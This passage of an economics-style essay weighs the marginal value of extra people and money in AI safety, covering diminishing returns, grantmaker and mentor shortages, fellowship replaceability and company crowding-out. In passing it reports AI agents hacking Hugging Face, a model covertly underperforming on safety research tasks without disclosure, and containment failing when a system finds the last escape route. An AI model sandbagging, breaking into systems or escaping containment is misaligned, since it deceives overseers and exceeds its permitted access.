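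Early workers can also be useful below the threshold because they attract others. In the table above, someone who joins the campaign of 50 saves about 10 expected lives, half as many as in the campaign of 200. If they persuade one more person to join, who would otherwise have done nothing as useful, the two options are about equal. If they persuade two or more, the small campaign is better. Many fields may start this way.

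But large movements attract people too. A march of 100,000 gets on the news, and some of the people who see it will come to the next one. The campaigns that ended slavery in the British Empire and the United States succeeded through broad coalitions, when slavery was already a prominent issue. So the chance to attract others is a reason to favour small fields only if an early recruit brings in more people than a later one would. That is plausible for a research field, where the first few people write the textbook and teach the first course, but less plausible for a protest.

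### The hidden zero

A donation achieves nothing if it doesn't change what anybody does, whatever the shape of the curve. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, write the good done by an extra donated dollar as a product of three factors:

(change in good / change in activity) × (change in activity / change in budget) × (change in budget / change in donation).

If any of the three factors is zero, so is their product. The last is the easiest to overlook, because a charity can rank first on the other two. For example, if a charity needs $10 million and a foundation has promised to pay whatever small donors don't, then when you give $1,000, the foundation gives $1,000 less and the charity still has $10 million.

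A writer for IEET, a technology think tank, argued that the charities effective altruists recommend would probably meet their needs even if individuals gave less. The writer reasoned that these charities can use only a limited amount of money, and that large donors who follow the same evidence have far more than that to give.

But the foundation still has the $1,000 it would otherwise have given. If it spends the money on its next-best project, your donation has in effect paid for that project. Your donation is worth nothing only if the foundation would have left the money in the bank, or if its next-best project is useless. This matters in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the philanthropic money in 2026. The value of donating to an organisation that Coefficient would have funded in full depends on how good Coefficient's next-best project is.

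The other factors can also be zero. A political campaign can nearly always spend more, because consultants and advertisers will take whatever donors offer, but the extra advertisements may not change any votes. *The absorption problem* points out that a cause's ability to absorb more money is different from its ability to do more good with it, and that the difference often grows as the sums do. A charity that spends its whole budget every year has therefore not shown that its returns are constant.

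### Which AI safety work follows which curve

AI safety includes work of nearly every kind described so far. Checking the records of what AI agents have done is like clearing rubbish from the yard. A second reviewer can check about as many records as the first, so returns stay close to constant until the reviewers have checked every record, then drop to almost nothing.

Broad research programmes, such as interpretability, contain many separate questions of varying difficulty. Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns under these conditions, though returns might diminish more slowly because the programmes are young. An η between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable guess for them and for technical AI safety as a whole, but the evidence is thin. If that guess is right and nothing else has changed, the 3.3-fold rise in funding since 2025 has cut the value of the next dollar by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3,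 and the rise since 2020 has cut it by a factor of 6 to 37. A donor who thought in 2020 that AI safety was 100 times as good as the next-best cause should therefore still prefer it, but one who thought it was five times as good should now prefer the other cause.

Some useful jobs need doing only once, and returns to these fall much faster. Developers learn something they badly need to know from the first good test of whether a model resists being shut down. A second test is a worthwhile check on the first. The designer of a sixth might do more good by testing for something else. An η of 2 is probably more accurate here, even though only a handful of people may be doing the work.

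New organisations have thresholds, as laws and treaties do. A group that wants to test the most advanced models needs secure computers, enough engineers and an agreement with an AI company before it can test anything. Money that gets it only halfway there buys no tests. A donor might therefore do better to give a whole gift to one such group than to split it equally between two.

Containment, which means keeping an AI system inside a closed environment, comes closest to a problem that is solved only when the last piece is in place. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face needed only one flaw. If an environment has ten ways out and engineers seal nine, a system that can find the tenth will still escape. Sealing the obvious ones holds weaker systems, so early work is useful. But as systems get better at finding flaws, more of the value of containment comes from closing the last gap, and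 the hundredth engineer to work on the problem may be the one who closes it.

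## What one more person or dollar adds now

In 2026, AI safety donors have more money than they can easily give away, and employers in the field complain that they can't find enough people. Yet training programmes turn away thousands of applicants. These facts are compatible because the field needs several things at once, and a shortage of one limits what the others can achieve.

### Vans and drivers

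A delivery charity with ten vans and six drivers gains nothing from an eleventh van, but a seventh driver puts another van on the road. Vans and drivers are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A single answer to whether the charity is crowded, based on its total "resources", would therefore be wrong for either a van donor or a new driver.

80,000 Hours scores a problem on people or money, whichever makes it look more crowded. On that score, the 3.3-fold rise in AI safety philanthropy since 2025 makes the field less attractive to donors and students alike. A simple model gives a different answer. Suppose that the amount of work a field does is

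√(M × L),

where M is its money and L is the number of people who can do the work. The next person adds ½√(M/L) and the next dollar adds ½√(L/M). If money rises 3.3-fold while the number of people rises by 30%, the next person gets about 1.6 times as much done as before, and the next dollar about 0.63 times as much.

The extra work may also be worth less, because researchers have already done some of the best projects. The table allows for this with η, the rate at which returns diminish, and sets the 2025 values at 1.

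| η | Value of the next person in 2026 | Value of the next dollar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

So more money doesn't always make a person's work more valuable. But in every row, the next person has become about 2.5 times as valuable relative to the next dollar. For a student with the skills the field lacks, the case for working in it rather than earning money to donate to it is therefore stronger than it was a year ago.

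### A shortage of grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, deciding which projects to fund. Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from increasing its impact, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who hires grantmakers at Coefficient, expected a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when a strong candidate turns down a job, Coefficient often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one.

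The $30 million is believable as an average. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave away $140 million in 2025 with three investigators, or about $47 million each. An extra grantmaker could add less than the average if the existing team had already found the best projects. But when the team tripled in size, Hazell thought it also roughly tripled its grants without doing less good per dollar. That would mean nearly constant returns to hiring grantmakers, although Hazell was judging his own team's work.

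Muehlhauser's point was that the $30 million would otherwise sit in an account for another year, so a grantmaker who moves it adds only the value of spending it a year sooner. If a dollar does a fifth less good when it arrives a year late, that value is equivalent to an extra $6 million. This is still a lot for one person to add in a year, and the figure is higher if Coefficient is still short of staff next year and the money would have gone unspent for longer.

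The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of people to investigate good projects was holding up their funding. He named five organisations, including METR and Palisade, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then grant millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works.

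Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can lack money for several reasons. Some want other funders so they depend less on Coefficient. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Others have had a grant recently or are waiting for an investigator. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding someone to start it, which takes longer than judging applications.

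A new grantmaker at Coefficient would help the organisations that are waiting, but organisations below its standard would stay short of money however many grantmakers it hired. An independent donor can still do some good by funding them, and may do more by supporting a group that wants to rely less on Coefficient.

These statements come from recruiters, who have little to lose by exaggerating how much the next recruit matters. But Coefficient also acts as though it is short of staff. It regularly hires fewer people than it planned, and it closed a call for proposals to free its grantmakers for other work. It could also be too picky, since it leaves posts empty rather than lower its standards. Muehlhauser said some jobs suit people straight out of university and gave four colleagues as examples, but a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

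### Too few seniors, too many juniors

Research organisations have a similar shortage. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. It concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise juniors, so organisations hire only juniors who need very little supervision.

Job advertisements fit this account. On 17 June 2026, the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. Four (about 6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and leaves out jobs that organisations fill through their contacts.

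An organisation that badly needs researchers can still be right to reject a capable graduate if it has nobody to supervise them. Suppose a senior researcher does 10 units of useful work a year and can supervise three juniors, who each do 4 units with supervision and none without it. A fourth junior would add nothing, because the senior has no time to supervise them. A second senior would add 10 units directly and another 12 by supervising three juniors the organisation would otherwise have rejected.

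MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Most of these mentors also have their own research to do, so doubling the number of fellows would require many more mentors as well as more money.

For a student, then, most of the value of joining may come years later. Someone who is the fourth junior today could be the second senior in 2032. That is worth a lot if dangerous systems are fifteen years away and very little if they are three years away.

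The student could also gain senior experience outside AI safety. Organisations can hire experienced finance and legal staff who know little about the field, though they usually want programme managers who know it well. Research managers are particularly scarce, and they don't have to be brilliant researchers. By one count, nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, so five years of security work at a bank might prepare a student better than a third fellowship.

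### Getting into a fellowship

Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than at Ivy League universities. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026.

The 3% figure understates a student's chances of getting into at least one programme, because people apply to several. If every programme accepted exactly 3% of applications, filling 2,000 places would take about 67,000 applications. If the average applicant sent five, about 13,000 people would be competing, and up to 15% of them would get a place.

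Finding a job after a fellowship may be harder. If organisations known for AI safety employ 1,200 to 1,700 people and grow by 21% to 40% a year, they will create roughly 250 to 680 new jobs in the next year. Departures will open up more, and AI companies and universities also hire fellows. Some people complete two fellowships in a year, so there are fewer people than places. But it is hard to see how 2,000 new researchers would all find jobs. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but other programmes and newer fellows may not match that rate, because MATS is among the most prestigious programmes and its earlier fellows had fewer graduates to compete with.

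Competition also takes up applicants' time. One comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* suggests that applicants might together spend thousands of hours applying for a single position. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) counts 2,203 applications for the summer programme. If each took only five hours, applicants would have spent about 11,000 hours on them, or more than five years of full-time work.

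### If someone else would have taken the place

Of those 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the stage where mentors considered them individually. Mentors ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Suppose the student who gets the last MATS offer would do 10 units of useful research during the programme, and the first person on the waiting list would do 9. If the student declines, MATS gives the place to that person, so by accepting, the student adds only 1 unit to the programme's research.

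The difference between the last applicant accepted and the first one rejected could easily be small. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, using 55 to 67 fellows from each of three earlier cohorts. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. MATS concluded that it could hope to identify people who were unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth precisely was "largely guesswork". If selectors can't distinguish between the two applicants at the cutoff, neither applicant has much reason to expect to be better than the other.

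The selection may still have been useful. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, so its data can't show how badly the applicants it rejected early would have done.

A place might also stay empty. If the student would do *a* units, the next applicant would do *b*, and the chance that the next applicant would fill the place is *p*, the student should expect to add

*a* − *p* × *b*.

When the student would contribute 10 units (*a*) and the replacement 9 (*b*), the student adds 1 unit if someone else would certainly fill the place, 5.5 if there is an even chance of that, and 10 if nobody would. So how much most applicants add depends much more on whether someone else would fill the place than on whether they are slightly better than that person.

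At MATS, with 63 people waiting, *p* must be close to 1. If Muehlhauser is right about grantmakers, *p* is often close to 0 for a strong candidate at Coefficient. Some policy fellowships fall in between, because they get plenty of applications but still leave places unfilled. Government jobs can also have few candidates, since they may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

The number of places can also grow. MATS is moving to three programmes a year, and having many good applicants makes it easier to persuade a funder to pay for more places. A strong applicant can therefore help create places as well as compete for them.

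The person who loses a place to the student may take one somewhere else, pushing out a third person, who applies to a fourth programme. The field gains a whole extra researcher if this chain ends with somebody filling a place that would have stayed empty, but only the small differences between the people in the chain if it ends with somebody giving up on the field. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that some people who were good enough but missed out only for lack of room may give up after a discouraging letter. The training programme ML4Good now has seven versions of its rejection letter, partly to direct people to places that suit them better. If that works, more chains should end with somebody filling an empty place.

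### What AI agents do to a newcomer's value

AI agents now do part of the work that fellows train for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

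OpenAI acknowledges that some of this improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But its staff value the agents. In one internal survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the newest model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

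This may be bad for juniors, depending on which part of the work they do. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with eight for writing code and running experiments and two for choosing the question and judging the results. If agents do all the coding and experiments, a researcher with good judgement can finish five projects in those ten days instead of one. Someone who can only code would be competing with the agents for work.

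OpenAI's agents still have the weaknesses this example assumes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that progress may slow as the tasks agents can't do take up more of researchers' time. Limited computing power could also slow it.

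Demand for researchers is changing in the same direction. Ryan Kidd of MATS divides them into "Connectors", who define new research agendas, "Iterators", who develop those agendas through experiments, and "Amplifiers", who help teams grow. Employers used to want Iterators most, but Kidd says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that this is starting to change as organisations grow and coding agents make the engineering easier.

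So far OpenAI has put more people on safety as its agents have improved. The working weeks it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other teams. This growth sped up after the Hugging Face hack, so alarm may explain it better than agents making human researchers more valuable.

AI agents may be a poorer substitute for people in safety than elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses OpenAI's finding that the model did about 40% less of the required work on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research, often without disclosing it. Such a model's work needs more careful checking by the senior researchers the field is short of.

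Human judgement may not stay scarce. OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind the company's two latest models, but staff who worked on the newer model's early training had developed some ideas in conversation with an agent. Infobae reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long. Judgement is also harder for students to learn, because researchers have usually learned it by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. A student who expects to need six years to become a good supervisor risks finding that the field no longer needs human supervisors by then.

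### How much more money the field could use

Agents also give the field a new way to spend money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If 1,000 safety researchers elsewhere did the same, they would spend $600 million a year without hiring anybody. Coefficient has begun encouraging the organisations it funds to ask for larger computing budgets. When money can buy labour this way, the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly than it did with the vans, though researchers still have to think of enough good experiments to run.

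Raising pay to attract more researchers is a less efficient use of money than it looks, because existing staff may need raises too. Suppose a research group pays ten people $200,000 a year each and can attract an eleventh only by offering $500,000. If it then has to pay everyone the same, its annual wage bill rises from $2 million to $5.5 million, so the extra researcher costs $3.5 million a year. That could still be worthwhile if the new researcher would otherwise have been making AI more powerful, or if the raise stops two of the others from leaving.

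One effective altruist, writing about how to spend the OpenAI Foundation's money, thinks research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. The writer would put the money into media and politics, where film crews, advertising agencies and lobbyists already exist. AI companies spent $105 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while one of the main safety groups, the CAIS Action Fund, spent $310,000.

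These industries could certainly spend the money, but it is less clear whether they would achieve much with it. The same writer describes *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, which took in $713,480 at American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. The writer blames poor distribution and points to *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media that reached 100 million households on Netflix. The writer may be right about distribution, but a film can reach that many people and still not change any laws.

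An extra dollar may do much more for a lobbying group than for a research charity, if the donor trusts the group's judgement. One critic of how donors fund the field argues that research charities have plenty of money while lobbying groups are still short of it. American donors can't deduct gifts to lobbying groups from their taxes, and many foundations avoid funding these groups.

New organisations could absorb a lot more money, but somebody has to lead them. Coefficient has launched Project Tailwind to find founders, especially among staff at AI companies. Within 12 days of first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it also approved $10 million for him to set up an institute, but that depended on a Fields medallist being willing to do the job. Kumar Garg, who runs the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard"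 and doesn't happen automatically once the money is there, according to KSL.

The timing of a gift also matters. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year, his dollars are worth more now. On the logarithmic model, if funding is about to double, a dollar spent this year does twice as much good as one spent next year. But the charity has to spend it this year, and if it has vacancies it can't fill, it will hold Kaufman's dollar until the new donors arrive.

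### When safety work could do harm

Everything so far assumes that another safety researcher does at least some good. Some critics think another researcher could do more harm than good, because safety research makes AI more useful and companies are more likely to release useful systems. For example, few people would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injured babies. If researchers fix that fault but leave a rarer and more dangerous one, they may have helped put the robot in millions of homes.

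Suppose that without more research, a company has a 20% chance of releasing a powerful system, and the system, if released, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 2%. Now suppose research cuts the risk from a released system to 6%, but also makes the company more confident, which raises the chance of release to 50%. The research has increased the total risk to 3%. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 10% to 6%.

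The disagreement is therefore largely about whether fear of an accident holds companies back. It sometimes does. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face hack while it strengthened its security and monitoring. People who improved the monitoring presumably helped to end the pause sooner. That was good if the monitoring now catches misbehaving agents, and bad if it mainly reassures OpenAI. Work that companies have little reason to do themselves and can't turn directly into a product, such as the mathematical theory of agents, is less likely to hasten a release, but also less likely to help soon.

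Some also worry that safety work makes building dangerous systems look respectable. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first, but believed that leading on safety meant building advanced models. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks their example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This is a stronger objection to working for an AI company than to working on safety elsewhere. It is also hard to test, because nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

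Some effective altruists would continue safety research even if they weren't sure it helped, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A reader of one such argument replied that programmes are often harder to stop, since people whose salaries depend on them will defend them and outsiders find them hard to judge. This objection is stronger now that the field receives a billion dollars a year than it was when a few dozen people worked in it.

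Most safety jobs probably don't make matters worse. Testing whether models resist shutdown, for example, is unlikely to speed up their release by much. But if a project does harm, its neglectedness is a reason against joining it. On the logarithmic model, the next person adds k/R, so when k is negative, a smaller R means more damage. The third person to join a harmful project would do a hundred times as much harm as the three-hundredth.

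## What other people's choices tell you

The students' argument also assumes that other people had no good reason to avoid working on rogue-AI risk, and that they won't soon start working on it. Either assumption could be wrong, just as a restaurant with free tables at seven may serve bad food or may be full by eight.

### When an empty field is bad news

One effective altruist has modelled what happens if people stay away for good reasons. The total good done in a field is

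(P + u) ln R,

where R is the amount of resources other people have put in, P is the importance and tractability you can see, and u is the importance and tractability you can't see. If a field is better than it looks, u is positive, and if it is worse than it looks, u is negative. This is the logarithmic model with the constant k split in two, so the next person adds

(P + u) / R.

You can't observe u, but other people's choices may be a clue to it. Suppose two causes look equally good to you, with a P of 110 each, and 1,000 people work on cause A and 100 on cause B. What you should expect depends on how much those people know that you don't.

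| What other people know about u | Expected u for A | Expected u for B | Next person on A adds | Next person on B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Something | +50 | −50 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Everything | +90 | −90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If everyone chose a cause at random, you can't learn anything about u from how many people chose each one, and you would do ten times as much good on B. If they know something, A's popularity suggests hidden strengths and B's unpopularity suggests hidden weaknesses, so you would do less than four times as much good on B. In the bottom row, other people know everything, share your values and go wherever they can do the most good. They keep moving until one more person would achieve the same in either cause, so you have no reason to prefer the less crowded one. A cause with nobody working on it would be no better than A or B, and probably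 worse, because somebody would have gone there if it were better.

Comparing only causes that look equally important and tractable doesn't solve this, because A and B already look the same. The model's author also noticed that 80,000 Hours gave very different problems nearly the same solvability scores, which amounts to assuming that crowding carries no information about solvability. If other people are even partly informed, neglected problems should tend to score lower on solvability.

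Charity is far from the bottom row, though. One reader of the model pointed out that when a share is cheap, many analysts have usually studied the company, whereas a charitable project may be short of money because hardly anyone has looked at it. Trying an unexamined idea also lets people learn whether it works, a benefit the model leaves out. But a donor who tests only new ideas and funds whichever do best in a single study will end up paying for some that were just lucky.

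### Why people passed over rogue AI

The small number of people working on a problem is encouraging only if others stayed away for reasons that have little to do with how much good the work does. Several such reasons apply to rogue AI.

The economist and politician Andrew Leigh lists some reasons for inaction in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Human survival is a global public good. If one country pays for safer AI, every other country is safer too, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Markets also underpay for safeguards, as Hao said. Politicians gain little from prevention, because a government that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to show for it. These reasons would hold however large the danger was, so inaction that results from them is not evidence that the danger is small.

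80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* also points out that future generations "can't vote or buy things", but this can't fully explain the neglect. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who estimated how much people alive today should spend to reduce the risk from AI if they cared nothing about future generations. The answer is 1% of GDP a year in some versions of his model and more than 8% in his main version. For the United States alone, 1% would be roughly $300 billion, about a hundred times what philanthropists and Anthropic together appear to spend on safety. So on Jones's figures, living people are neglecting their own interests as well. Either they are failing to cooperate, or they don't believe his assumptions about how large the risk is and how much spending can reduce it.

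AI companies might spend little on safety even if they thought the danger was enormous, so their low spending may not be good evidence that the danger is small, even though they know more about their systems than anyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Arriving first improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each company ignores the losses that a catastrophe would impose on the others. In the main case, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a limit on research that applied to all three, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

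Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of competition until the companies chose to race that fast. The model therefore can't show that real companies behave this way, but it shows that companies could race towards a danger they fully understood. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a different model, in which companies may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

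Other explanations are more of a problem for the students. Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesperson, said that others gave these risks too little attention partly because the risks seemed speculative. If people just dislike thinking about unfamiliar disasters, we can't infer anything about u from their neglect, but u is negative if they thought about this one and sensibly concluded that it was too unlikely to matter.

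What you can infer from how few people work on a problem depends partly on how progress would be rewarded. A political scientist who found a reliable way to prevent wars would become famous, and governments would have good reason to use the discovery. If few people work on that problem, the most likely explanation is that it is very hard. But in 2016, a researcher who found a better way to control advanced AI could expect little money or status, so talented people might have stayed away from promising work.

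### Whether experts had looked and said no

The most worrying possibility is that AI researchers examined the argument and rejected it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks.

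Many of these researchers hadn't examined the case for worry closely, however. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with almost any goal will find it useful to keep running and gather resources. That idea is central to the case, so a researcher who doesn't know it can hardly have weighed the case properly. Those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to agree that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

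Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the survey supports this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, which explains only about 5% of the variation. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary. And participants' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage about AI risk, though you would expect a change if they had been sceptical only because they hadn't heard the argument. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that paid for the study.

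In the same survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field didn't ask whether safety research was likely to succeed, so we can't tell from the survey how many stayed out of it because they thought the problem was hopeless.

The belief that AGI is too far away is a reason to doubt the value of the work, so it counts against the students. But that belief can go out of date, and forecasts of human-level AI have moved much closer. A researcher who ignored rogue AI in 2015 because they expected it to be a problem for the 2060s may have chosen sensibly, but that choice is poor evidence about the value of working on it now.

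The past neglect of rogue AI seems to be weak evidence against working on it. Companies and governments had strong reasons to neglect it even if it mattered, and many experts hadn't studied the argument, though some had. A student who treats the low headcount only as a reason to work on the problem is using the top row of the table, when something between the top and middle rows would be more realistic.

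### What the newcomers know

If people staying out of a field counts as evidence, so does people entering it. Since 2025, funders who know the field well have greatly increased their giving, and staff at AI companies have signed petitions and resigned in protest. In the model, the new money raises R, which makes the next dollar less valuable, but it should also raise your estimate of u.

New funders' choices may raise your estimate of how good the cause is, but probably not by enough to offset the money they add. Philanthropic funding has risen about 3.3-fold since 2025, so if nothing else had changed, the next dollar would be worth 30% of what it was. If the new funders' judgement persuades you that the cause is 50% better than you thought, the next dollar is worth about 45% of what it was. To cancel the effect of the new money, you would have to conclude that the cause is 3.3 times as good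 as you thought, which is a lot to infer from other people's behaviour.

A student can also learn very little about u from some of the money. Anthropic's founders were worried about safety long before their shares were worth billions. If they now give some of that wealth to AI safety, it will be because they have become rich, not because they have discovered that the danger is greater than they thought. Their gifts would still make the field more crowded.

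Coefficient Giving is a better example of a funder that changed its mind, because it cited faster AI progress and shorter forecasts as reasons for spending more. A student can see that progress too, and may already have raised P because of it. Also raising u because Coefficient responded to that progress would count it twice.

Imitation weakens the evidence further. Suppose a careful funder is twice as likely to support an important cause as an unimportant one. If three funders investigate independently and all support it, the odds that it is important rise by a factor of eight. If one investigates and the other two copy its decision, the odds only double. Since Coefficient provides so much of the money, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether smaller funders reach their own conclusions or follow its lead.

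Warnings from company staff are more informative in one respect, because staff see systems and incidents that outsiders don't. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that even Roon, an OpenAI researcher widely treated as an unofficial company spokesman, seemed spooked by the hack. But people who think AI is extraordinarily powerful are more likely to join an AI company, so their alarm partly reflects what they believed when they applied. A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who used to be calm, or who gives something up to make it, as Coxon did when he resigned.

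Executives who call for regulation may be acting in their companies' interests. In an economic model described in UChicago News, a company may support rules for the whole industry because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. This self-interest is not much of a reason to dismiss the danger, because the companies in the model want the rules out of fear of a catastrophe. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would need some other motive, such as hurting smaller competitors.

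### If companies would do the work anyway

The other half of the premise is about the future. According to Transformer, AI companies increasingly do safety work themselves. Some of this work is profitable because it helps prevent the lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity that can follow when a model deletes customers' files or breaks into another company's servers. In 2026 a writer on effective altruism argued that companies will therefore fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do more of the same work, the companies can do less of it.

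A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company divides a fixed budget between safety and capabilities, and its commercial benefit is

a ln S + b ln C,

where S is the value of the safety work it can use, C is what it spends on capabilities, and a and b are constants. It does best when a/S = b/C, so it wants a fraction a/(a + b) of the total to be safety work. If that fraction is 6% and the budget is $10 billion, it spends $600 million on safety.

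Now a donor gives a charity $100 million to do exactly the safety work the company would have done, and the charity publishes the results. The company in effect has $10.1 billion and wants 6% of it, or $606 million, to go to safety. The charity already covers $100 million of that, so the company cuts its own safety budget from $600 million to $506 million and moves the other $94 million to capabilities. The donation has added $6 million to safety and $94 million to capabilities.

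Real companies don't adjust this precisely, and a charity's work is rarely a perfect substitute for a company's. But the example shows why a donor should ask whether an AI company would be likely to do the project itself within a few months. A student who takes a company job making a product more reliable can also free up money for capabilities, if the company would otherwise have paid someone else more to do the job equally well.

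Even when a market supplies too little safety, it can undo most of what a volunteer adds. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the agencies and their customers get part of the benefit. But it still chooses the level that suits it best, so if someone gives it free safety training, it has less reason to pay for its own. A legal minimum, however, changes what the supplier has to do. In the model, minimum standards raise investment in safety, though very strict ones could drive the supplier out of the market.

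Tsoy's model covers everyday mistakes and deliberately leaves out catastrophes. Companies have a weaker commercial motive to prevent catastrophes, since a company can't lose more than it has, however many people are harmed.

### When a volunteer still adds something

The writer who proposed the commercial argument doesn't conclude that safety jobs at AI companies are useless. People who care about preventing a catastrophe may do the work better than people who only want a good result on a safety test. For example, testers might catch fewer lies because a researcher has made the model more honest, or because the researcher has accidentally trained it to lie more skilfully. The test results improve equally either way, and a company under pressure might accept either model, but only the honest one is safer.

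A comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* raises the same doubt about academics who help by accident. If the doubt is justified, a company can pay for as much work as a dedicated researcher would do without getting work that is as good.

Companies may also spend more on preventing catastrophes than commercial motives alone would explain, in which case the model doesn't fully describe them. But relying on this would be unwise. OpenAI promised a fixed share of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, and critics say the team never received it.

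Another reason to expect a newcomer's work to matter is that companies take time to reach the level of safety that would suit them. The newsletter Interconnects notes that the agents' misbehaviour at OpenAI developed over months, and that in some cases the company didn't know about the hacks for weeks. It describes the leading companies as continually "underwater" in the work they feel they should do. Such companies have not yet done even the safety work that is in their own interest.

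Suppose a new monitoring method would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and a company would develop it in a year anyway. Someone who develops it now makes it available a year earlier. If there is a one in five chance that the catastrophe it prevents would come during that year, they reduce the risk by a fifth of two percentage points, or 0.4 points. That is still a very large contribution for one person.

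### When companies respond by going faster

Safety work can also make a company confident enough to take more risks, much as drivers with safer cars may drive faster. *Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can cancel the benefit completely. Suppose the chance of surviving the development of AI is

e^(−C/S),

where C is how far the company pushes capabilities and S is the amount of safety work. Suppose also that the company's benefit is C if everyone survives and zero if they don't, and that it would get no benefit from stopping. It then maximises C × e^(−C/S), which it does by setting C equal to S. The chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If safety researchers double S, the company doubles C and everyone is in as much danger as before.

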